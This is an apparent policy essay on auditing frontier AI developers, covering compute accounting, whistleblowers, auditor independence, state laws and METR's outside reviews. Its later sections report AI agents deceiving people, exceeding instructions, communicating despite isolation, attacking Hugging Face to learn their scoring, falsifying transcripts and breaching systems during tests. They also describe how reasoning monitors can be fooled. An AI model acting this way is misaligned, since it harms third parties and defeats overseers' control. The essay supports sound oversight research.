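100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 31,500,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 operations

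A training run at the legal threshold of 10^26 operations would use about 8 percent of the computing that the company's chips can do in a year. The company could therefore account for 92 percent of its computing and still hide the training of an entire frontier model in the rest. The secret run would need about 8,000 of the chips for a year, or all of them for 29 days.

The auditor would first estimate the total number of operations from purchase records, electricity bills and logs from the software that assigns work to chips. The auditor would then match that total against the declared training runs, experiments and customer use, and investigate the remainder. The 40 percent figure is the weak point in this estimate, because if the auditor knew only that the average was between 35 and 45 percent, the total would range from 1.1 × 10^27 to 1.4 × 10^27 operations. A developer could hide three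 frontier training runs within that uncertainty alone.

A company could also rent chips under another name or label a training run as customer service. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests data diodes, devices that would continuously send a small, agreed amount of information out of a data center but let nothing in. The auditor could use them to check that the chips were still running an audited model rather than training a new one.

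Compute accounting works best against large secret runs. The reinforcement learning that took Larch's model over the legal threshold used 3 × 10^25 operations, 2.4 percent of this company's yearly total, and removing a finished model's safeguards could take far less. An auditor who accounted for 99 percent of the computing could rule out a secret run of 10^26 operations or more, but not a secret dangerous model.

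### People who know about the deception

A large deception involves many people, and some of them may report it. Suppose 30 employees know about a secret training run, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 79 percent. If only three people know that Larch deleted a test result, the chance falls to 14 percent. Whistleblowers are therefore useful alongside compute accounting for detecting large runs, but they are a poor substitute for the evaluation log. In practice, employees' decisions to report are not independent, because colleagues influence one another. Engineers at Volkswagen kept their emissions-cheating software secret for years.

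For their highest assurance level, Brundage and his co-authors propose paying people who reveal unaccounted-for computing or stolen weights. A reward would help offset the risk to a whistleblower's career. California law also protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, and it would probably be a violation for Larch to lie to its auditor about catastrophic risk.

The auditors have less protection. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that California's legislators cut protections for outside evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute. A confidentiality agreement could therefore stop Larch's auditor from warning a regulator, or even Larch's board, if managers ignored a serious danger. A law that requires audits should let auditors warn the state despite such agreements, because they may have the best evidence of the danger.

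Whistleblowers also need someone competent to report to. In a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, every respondent from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. People who answer such a survey may be unusually distrustful, but California's government does have little AI expertise. The Attorney General's office has announced it is hiring an expert.

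Auditors can also arrive unannounced. An inspector who visits a data center at short notice can count the chips before anyone has time to move them and interview engineers before managers agree on a story. Looking at a chip won't reveal what it is calculating, so the inspector still needs the logs. Auditors could also work permanently inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and the largest banks.

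Finally, several teams could audit the same company separately. If each had a 60 percent chance of catching a deception, and their failures were unrelated, two teams would both miss it only 16 percent of the time. If both relied on the same forged log, the second team would barely improve the chance of catching it, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for teams with "no shared dependencies".

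### What works in 2026

| Method | What it can confirm | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model signatures | The public service uses the audited model | Usable for open models; secret models need a trusted copy |
| Secure enclaves | A particular model got a particular test result | Tried on a small commercial model |
| Hardware attestation | Each answer came from the audited model | In commercial use for privacy; a prototype for audits |
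| Tamper-evident logs | Nobody has changed or deleted a recorded result | Established technology, if the company records everything |
| Proofs of training | A declared model came from the declared training | Research |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A calculation followed the rules, without revealing it | Research; far too slow for frontier models |
| Compute accounting | No secret run exceeded a certain size | Rough estimates possible from company records; tamper-proof measurement is research |
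| Interviews, visits and whistleblowers | Whether records match what staff saw | Usable now, with weak legal protection |

An auditor in 2026 could therefore make deception riskier and more expensive for Larch, but could not rule it out.

### Whether carelessness matters more

Some people would fund simpler audits first because they think carelessness causes most safety failures. Known cases give this view some support. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. They also describe companies that served the open model Kimi K2 so differently that some matched the reference version only 61 to 72 percent of the time on one measure. Both problems could occur without anyone lying, and an AAL-2 audit is designed to catch carelessness. Audits at the two higher levels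 would cost more and are not yet feasible.

Known cases of deception are a biased sample because they exclude deceptions that were never discovered. Volkswagen's cheating on official emissions tests, for example, went undetected until someone measured its cars' emissions on the road. A minimum risk threshold would give developers more reason to deceive auditors.

The two options also overlap, because methods that detect deception can catch honest mistakes. A signature that exposes a substituted model also exposes a bug, and Schnabl and colleagues point out that their system would catch a company that accidentally mixed up its audit results or released the wrong version. Most of the money should probably go to AAL-2 audits for now, with some set aside for trials of the harder methods on leading models.

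Developers should start keeping tamper-evident records immediately, because an auditor in 2028 can't create a trustworthy log of a training run that finished in 2026. These records may eventually have to withstand tampering by the models as well as the staff. In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to undermine an audit with very sophisticated schemes, but that auditors would eventually have to plan for it.

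## Who may audit, who pays and who oversees the auditors

Good records help only if the auditor is willing to report what they contain. Under the Illinois act, Larch will choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and decide whether to rehire the firm. Larch is not allowed to tie the fee to the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

Larch also controls access to its models. Many evaluation groups do research that depends on seeing new models early, and Larch could respond to a harsh report by inviting someone else next time. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's AB 1405, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

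Two failures show the danger of such conflicts. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Congressional investigators found that some of those employees had not passed safety concerns on to the FAA.

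### The Gujarat trial

Pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India, provide better evidence than scandals, which can't show how common the problem is or what would fix it. Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. The most polluting factories had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of this system in a two-year experiment with private audit firms, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

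Gujarat already had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the measurements. This suggests that some auditors were not taking them.

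The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 control factories continued as before. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that control factories reported paying. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

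In the control group, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

Some audit firms worked for both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when they worked under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest auditors. The higher fee alone does not explain it, because Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

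The trial can't show which reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the reforms together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with some repeat visits. If nobody repeated the readings, a factory could bribe an auditor it had not chosen. If the fee didn't cover the work, even an assigned auditor might skip it.

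Three differences make the trial an uncertain guide to AI auditing. A second measurement can settle what a chimney emits, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether Larch's safeguards are adequate. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories, far more than there are AI auditors and frontier developers. Gujarat's regulator also often punished factories when it had evidence of a violation, so factories had good reason to care whether a report was accurate. The trial is still strong evidence that whoever chooses and pays an auditor can affect what the auditor reports.

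### Taking the choice and the payment away from the developer

The closest equivalent for AI would be a state agency assigning Larch its auditor. Larch could then no longer shop for a lenient firm or threaten to replace a strict one. Assigning auditors would cost little, but the match could be bad. If only three firms were qualified and one had recently advised Larch, the agency would have two to choose from, and possibly neither would know much about biological weapons. Larch would also have to show its secrets to people it had not chosen. The agency could let Larch reject an auditor for a good reason, such as a close tie to a competitor, without letting it pick the replacement.

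A common fund would pay the auditors. Suppose ten developers each need an AAL-2 audit, which *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates would cost about $1 million, and a second team repeats two of the audits each year, the same proportion as in Gujarat. The total would be $12 million, or $1.2 million per developer. This is 0.24 percent of revenue even for a developer at the $500 million coverage threshold, so cost is not the main obstacle.

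Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the first money. No single company could then punish an auditor by withholding payment. But the Forum is the developers' own association, and its members might all prefer lenient audits. A levy set by law would be safer, because the companies could not cut it after a bad year. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool the money. Anthropic has also called for government or pooled funding of evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

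Insurers could pay instead. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so *Frontier AI Auditing* describes them as natural clients for auditors. Two of its co-authors work for an AI insurer. Having insurers pay works better for ordinary failures than for catastrophes. If Larch's policy pays out at most $1 billion, its insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion. The paper also acknowledges that insurance suits the risks of using AI products better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

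Business customers could also share the cost, although a bank that buys Larch's chatbot probably cares more about whether it gives wrong answers than about whether it could help someone make a nerve agent. Charities already fund much of the work, but Tech Policy Press calls their support unpredictable and insufficient.

*Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't choose among these models. It calls for research and for progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026. Illinois passed its audit requirement in mid-2026 and left the developer to choose and pay the auditor.

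None of these models would fully remove Larch's control over access. Even if the state paid for the audit, an evaluation group might soften its report to keep Larch's cooperation on other research. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. They also asked developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control over their findings and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. With several groups, Larch would gain less by excluding one, and a softened report would be easier to spot. Developers could refuse these requests, so a legal right of access would protect evaluators better.

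### Rules that leave the developer in charge

Most professions let clients choose and pay their auditors, with other rules meant to limit the conflict of interest. One common rule limits how much of a firm's income may come from a single client, typically to 10 or 15 percent. That limit is hard to meet in an industry with so few developers. If a specialist firm audits six developers for equal fees and does no other work, each provides 16.7 percent of its income. The firm would need at least seven such clients to meet a 15 percent limit and ten to meet a 10 percent limit.

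A firm could also meet the limit by earning income from other work. With a 10 percent limit, a firm that earned $1 million from Larch would need a total income of at least $10 million. A large accounting firm would pass easily, but a small evaluation group with better knowledge of the models might not. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI may need a higher limit. A legislature could start with a high limit and lower it as the market grows, although the early audits would then be the least independent.

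A cooling-off period stops people from auditing work they recently did. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client company in the previous 12 months. Brundage and his co-authors also want a waiting period before auditors can go to work for clients, since an auditor who hopes to be hired by a client may avoid offending it. Mondaq's summary of AB 1405 mentions no such rule.

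Waiting periods shrink the pool of available experts. Many people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a developer or own shares in one, and they may be unable to sell shares in a private company quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let recent employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors but not lead an audit. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the audited company, and everyone else would have to disclose theirs.

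People usually cite Enron when arguing for a ban on auditors selling consulting to the companies they audit. Suppose an AI developer pays a firm $1 million for an audit and $5 million for advice on computer security. The audit fee doesn't depend on the result, but the firm could lose the larger contract by writing a critical report. A ban would remove that pressure, though some firms might give up auditing because consulting pays better. It would also affect evaluation groups that help developers design tests. AB 1405 forbids auditors from evaluating their own prior work. It also bars audits where a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity. That might cover the security contract, but less clearly than a ban on consulting would.

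Requiring a signature is the least burdensome remedy. Both states do so, and Brundage and his co-authors cite evidence from financial auditing that making the lead auditor sign improves the results. A signature puts a named person's reputation at risk, but it does little if nobody ever checks the work.

The Illinois act relies mainly on one sentence to keep auditors independent. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly doesn't define "financial interest". The rule clearly allows the audit fee and probably forbids an audit firm from owning shares in Larch, but it is uncertain whether it covers a large consulting contract. The rule applies to the firm, while the act only requires the firm to list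 the conflicts of the people on the audit team. On a plain reading, a lead auditor with personal shares in Larch might only have to disclose them.

| | Gujarat before the trial | Gujarat trial | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | The developer | The client |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The developer, whatever the result | The client |
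| Limits on past ties | No more than three years with one factory | Random assignment | No financial interest between firm and developer | 12-month cooling-off; no review of own work |
| Routine repeat checks | None | 20 percent of readings | None | None |
| Penalty for a bad auditor | Loss of certification | Lower pay in the second year | None specific to auditors | Removal from the registry |

Both state laws resemble the old system in Gujarat on the points that the trial changed. They may still work better than it did, because AI auditors have public reputations to protect and a $1 million fee should at least cover the cost of running the tests. But auditors in Gujarat still filed false reports, even though they were certified and could be removed.

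Evaluators have written their own rules. Transluce, METR, RAND, AVERI and four other organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards, the first of which is AEF-1. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, payment under AEF-1 should not depend on the findings, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Reports must identify the evaluator and state the scope, any limits on access and any restrictions on publication. AEF-1 also supports evaluators' freedom to choose their methods.

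These rules are more specific than the Illinois clause. A reader who learned that Larch had provided 60 percent of an evaluator's income and could veto publication would have reason to be cautious. But disclosure doesn't make the evaluator less dependent on Larch, and the Forum can't make Larch hire an evaluator that follows the Forum's standard. Illinois could give AEF-1 legal force by naming it as one of the "best practices" that auditors must follow under the act.

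### The shortage of auditors

Strict independence rules can leave too few people to conduct audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known groups, had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which specializes in tests for deception, had 15 to 20.

A workforce of 300 could be enough for annual audits at the lower assurance levels. If an AAL-2 audit takes ten people six months, ten audits a year need 50 full-time workers, a sixth of the total. But many of those 300 people work for governments or do research they would not want to give up, and several audits may need the same biologist. Brundage and his co-authors think the field could probably audit most developers at the lower levels but could not immediately audit all of them at the highest.

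The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. Their members would face the audits, so they had an interest in saying this. Their complaint about the lack of standard procedures and professional discipline is fair, but AB 1405 was meant to supply some of both.

Few organizations have expertise in both auditing and frontier models. Writing in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski say that large accounting firms can check a company against a written set of controls, which is the kind of audit Illinois requires, but lack a way to combine that method with expertise in frontier models. Evaluation groups have that expertise, but they test models instead of certifying compliance. The Malackowskis founded an AI assurance company and would benefit from demand for a new profession,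 but their description is plausible.

The Illinois act forbids auditors from having a financial interest in the developer they audit. An unpaid research partnership may bias an evaluator, but the clause probably doesn't cover it, so it goes too far to suggest that the act bars evaluators with research ties to a developer from auditing that developer.

The two groups could work together. An accounting firm could lead Larch's audit, examine its controls and sign the report, while METR tested the model and another group tested its knowledge of biology. But each might leave responsibility for the whole audit to the others. The accountants might accept a test result they didn't understand, and the evaluators might never learn that Larch had ignored its release procedure. Brundage and his co-authors would make the lead auditor responsible for all of it, including the choice of subcontractors.

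California's AB 1405 may favor accountants as audit leaders, because it treats licensed accountants in good standing as already meeting some of its rules on independence and reporting. This avoids duplicate regulation, but an accounting license does not show whether someone can tell a hard test of a model from an easy one.

Universities are the most obvious source of new auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training professors and graduate students to do audits part-time, under an accreditation program with a basic qualification and specialist qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. Many of these students will later want jobs at AI companies, so the program would need rules on conflicts of interest. Small audit firms may refuse to audit the riskiest models because one lawsuit from a developer could bankrupt them. Brundage and his co-authors propose limited legal protection for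 auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice.

### Who audits the auditors

In Gujarat, engineers repeated the auditors' measurements. Somebody would likewise have to recheck the work of AI auditors, and would need the authority to act on what they found.

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal. It decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates their work and can fine them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar nonprofit for AI. It would write standards for auditors, subject to government approval. It could also repeat an audit with the same access to see whether a second team reached the same conclusion, and take away an auditor's credentials. As a private body, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it hire people whom AI companies also want. Several governments could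 appoint board members so that no single one controlled it, and many of the seats would go to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

The PCAOB is a better model for inspecting auditors than for making them independent. As Duflo and colleagues note, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the reform that created the PCAOB did not require it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. An AI version of the PCAOB would work best if auditors were also assigned to companies or paid from a common fund. It could be small, since one competent team could repeat two of ten audits a year.

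California's registry is a lighter form of oversight. The state can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. But the state will mostly depend on complaints, and neither Larch nor its auditor has a reason to complain about a lenient audit. In 2025, the responsible agency estimated that an earlier version of the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee. That is nearly as much as the ten audits in the example above, although the registry will cover auditors of many kinds of AI. Illinois has neither a registry nor a board.

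Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed stronger oversight in a draft federal bill in June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license audit organizations, set their conflict-of-interest rules, review their results and suspend those that broke the rules. An agency that saw every result could notice that one firm never found anything wrong, but it would need to repeat some audits to learn whether that firm was lenient or had careful clients.

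Government testing institutes are the best candidates to repeat auditors' tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, far more than any of the nonprofit evaluators. It also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with institutes from nine other members, including the United States, the European Union and Singapore. In July 2026 the network published guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. The guidance doesn't give the institutes power to discipline auditors, but they could repeat a sample of tests, as Gujarat's engineering colleges did, and send the results to a body that has that power.

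Other evaluators can provide a cheaper check if they can see the work. Siegel-Singh argues that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge their quality. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, Canada's institute also favors openness but would withhold sensitive material such as biological test data and methods of breaking safeguards. That material often matters most in a catastrophic risk audit, so openness can't replace an inspector with full access.

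### Private, public or mixed auditing

Supporters of private auditing point out that private firms can pay higher salaries and adopt new methods faster than a government agency. Several competing firms may also find problems that a single official team would miss. And a private auditor can remain skeptical when the government wants a model released quickly, perhaps because the military wants to use it.

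A public auditor has no client to please and can see secret intelligence about people who might misuse a model. It also has a better claim than a private auditor to decide questions that affect everyone's safety. But governments have few AI experts, and officials may want to help a national company or punish one they dislike. Public inspection can also be done badly, as Gujarat's High Court believed it was when it turned to private auditors.

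In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating frontier AI along the lines of the FAA, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a power to block unsafe releases. The Boeing case is a warning about combining testing and that power carelessly. The FAA had the legal authority to stop the 737 MAX, but it relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the evidence, so those employees could leave the agency without the information it needed to act. Outside testers would be an improvement, but less of one if Larch could choose and replace them.

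A mixed system could keep private auditors but have public bodies control their incentives. An agency would assign each auditor and pay it from a levy on developers, a testing institute would repeat a sample of the work, and an oversight body would discipline firms that audited badly. This is close to what worked in Gujarat, where private firms kept doing the audits under different rules. The system would cost the largest developers very little, but they could no longer choose their auditors.

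It would also depend on the agency's honesty. An administration that wanted a lenient report could assign the weakest firm or cut the budget for repeat checks. Random assignment, a levy fixed by law and published results would make this harder. Illinois could add repeat checks before its first audits in 2028 even if it let developers choose their auditors. We can't tell from the Gujarat trial how much repeat checks would achieve on their own, but they would be the quickest way to find out whether the audits are any good.

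## What outside assessments of AI companies have found so far

Developers have voluntarily let outsiders examine their models and safety claims several times, but in each case the developer helped set the terms. The nonprofit evaluator METR has published much of the most detailed work and has been unusually open about what it gave up to get access.

### Anthropic's sabotage reports

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two models it had already released, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting against its developer's wishes in a way that contributes to a later disaster, for example by spoiling safety research or corrupting the data that will train future models. METR reviewed the report from August 20 to October 26.

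According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR had interviewed one by the time it published the review.

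METR's most useful discovery came from asking Anthropic a follow-up question about how it had trained one of its models. Developers monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, partly to look for bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report. The original claim looks like an honest mistake, and readers of the published report could not have caught it.

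METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the argument. It thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4's good behavior in tests was not a result of recognizing that it was being tested. A draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic fixed many of these, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new. METR also told Anthropic that its claims to have found no worrying incidents would be more convincing if it put more effort into collecting and recording incidents.

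METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, in effect, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates were also among the few redactions that METR considered material to its conclusions. The public therefore could not see the estimates and had to rely on METR, which had itself relied on Anthropic.

No release depended on the outcome. Anthropic (2025) called the report a pilot and said it was not "load-bearing" under its policy, because Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant capability threshold.

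The next review, of the newer Claude Opus 4.6, appeared in March 2026, weeks after the model's release. METR (2026) again agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it found several of the supporting claims weak and noticed some mild misbehavior that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. If a law required audits before release, auditors would lack that evidence and their conclusions would be less certain, but the developer could still hold the model back.

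METR was more critical of Anthropic's case on automated AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objects that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

A compliance audit like the one in Illinois might not have produced any of these criticisms, since most of them concern the quality of Anthropic's reasoning rather than whether it followed its framework. A legal duty could still have helped METR by giving it the right to choose which employees to interview.

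### Testing before release

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release by agreement with the developers. They have also looked for weaknesses in products' defenses. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American center had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. It also reported that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Developers can act on such flaws more easily than on a disagreement about the probability of sabotage, because they can reproduce and fix them.

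Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. Because anyone who downloaded the models could retrain them, OpenAI tried to make them as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, then measured the result. The experts commented on this method, and OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations but not others. Early review is especially important for such models because a developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded. The arrangement was voluntary, so OpenAI had the final say. A statute could have required it to get the experts' agreement, or at least to wait for a second round of comments.

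In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Dean Ball thought this system had become a license in practice. A statute might not have produced more testing than the order did, but it could have specified what developers had to show.

### Four companies at once

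METR's broadest assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's unedited reasoning, along with confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

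METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the AI agents it assessed could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become considerably more plausible within months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) drew on tests, public records, and incidents that the companies had reported to METR privately. According to the report, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to seem to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

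A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But METR thought a real model would find this very hard, because Anthropic can monitor a model's reasoning. If the software had also been reading the researcher's notes, it would have caught them almost immediately.

Transparency laws would not have given the public these findings. Developers send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but those summaries stay confidential. METR, an outside assessor, published its account of four companies two months after the assessment period ended.

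To get the companies to take part, METR let any of them withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers would learn little about which one has the weakest safeguards. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

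A legal duty would have added the most here, because it could have ended the right to withdraw and required a separate finding for each company. But companies might have volunteered fewer incidents if an unfavorable finding could lead to a penalty.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, and about two weeks later OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

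METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they were still looking for a way to pass. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

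Agents had falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale. They were trying to fool a scoring program rather than an auditor, but an auditor would have relied on the same records.

METR originally planned a two-day visit to OpenAI. After it questioned how OpenAI had selected the data, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied a more complete set. METR ended up with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". It also acknowledged that the data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity.

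The scope of METR's review left out some of the most important questions for a regulator. METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, or the earlier incidents during training. It could therefore describe what the agents had done but not judge whether OpenAI had done enough to stop it from happening again. OpenAI published its own account on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen it in advance.

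METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

Afterward, according to The Decoder, METR said that investigators conducting a full investigation would need to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for signs of similar behavior. A law could guarantee this access after a serious incident and let the investigators set the scope. It should also let a company bring in outside investigators before the state appoints any, since METR's quick start was one of the main advantages of the voluntary arrangement.

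### When testing causes the harm

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several in 2026 that began with a safety or capability test. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. By the end of September it had reported four cases of its models entering other people's systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and Google reported breaches in tests that the contractor Irregular was running. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

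Not every unsanctioned action is a break-in, and the rate depends on the model and the test. But if 8 percent of runs include an unsanctioned action, an auditor who does 50 independent runs under the same conditions has about a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one. Developers, contractors and a government institute have all had such incidents, so hiring an outsider does not by itself make a test safe.

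This is a serious problem for an audit law, because a good test of a dangerous capability is itself risky. At AAL-2, Larch's auditor could remove every safeguard from the model and give it hacking tools. If the auditor also connected the model to the internet to make the test realistic, the model could attack someone with no connection to Larch. Cutting the internet connection is safer, but without it a model may be more likely to detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

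The auditor rules in Illinois and California mainly concern competence, independence and reporting, and would not have prevented these breaches. A better law would require testers to have someone who didn't design the test environment check that it is sealed before they put the model in it. Someone with the power to stop the test should watch it throughout. If a test needs an outside connection, the tester should allow connections only to named destinations whose owners have agreed.

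The contract should also state whether the developer or the tester is responsible for containment, because each may assume the other has checked it. If a model gets out, the tester should have to tell the victim and the state promptly, even if nobody is hurt. California's definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow for this reporting requirement, as the Hugging Face case showed. Auditors who ignore the containment rules should lose the limited legal protection that Brundage and his co-authors want for auditors who act in good faith.

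These rules should also apply to developers' own tests. If outside tests were banned, companies would still run their own, and fewer people would be able to notice a badly designed one. But a legal duty to audit would increase the number of people handling models that lack safeguards, so the containment rules should take effect first.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development and committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI promised to do the same. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

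Anthropic's staff can share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture, because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it when there is a strong enough reason. Withholding details of the architecture could matter because METR's confidence in the spring that companies could usefully monitor a model's reasoning depended partly on knowing that the architecture prevented the model from doing long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The evaluators would need to know if Anthropic changed that design.

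The new arrangement gives METR more freedom to publish than it had before:

| METR's work | Time | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4 sabotage report | Nearly ten weeks in 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text first, under a nondisclosure agreement, and changed nothing |
| Four-company assessment | One month in early 2026 | No approval of the public report, but each company could redact its own confidential information |
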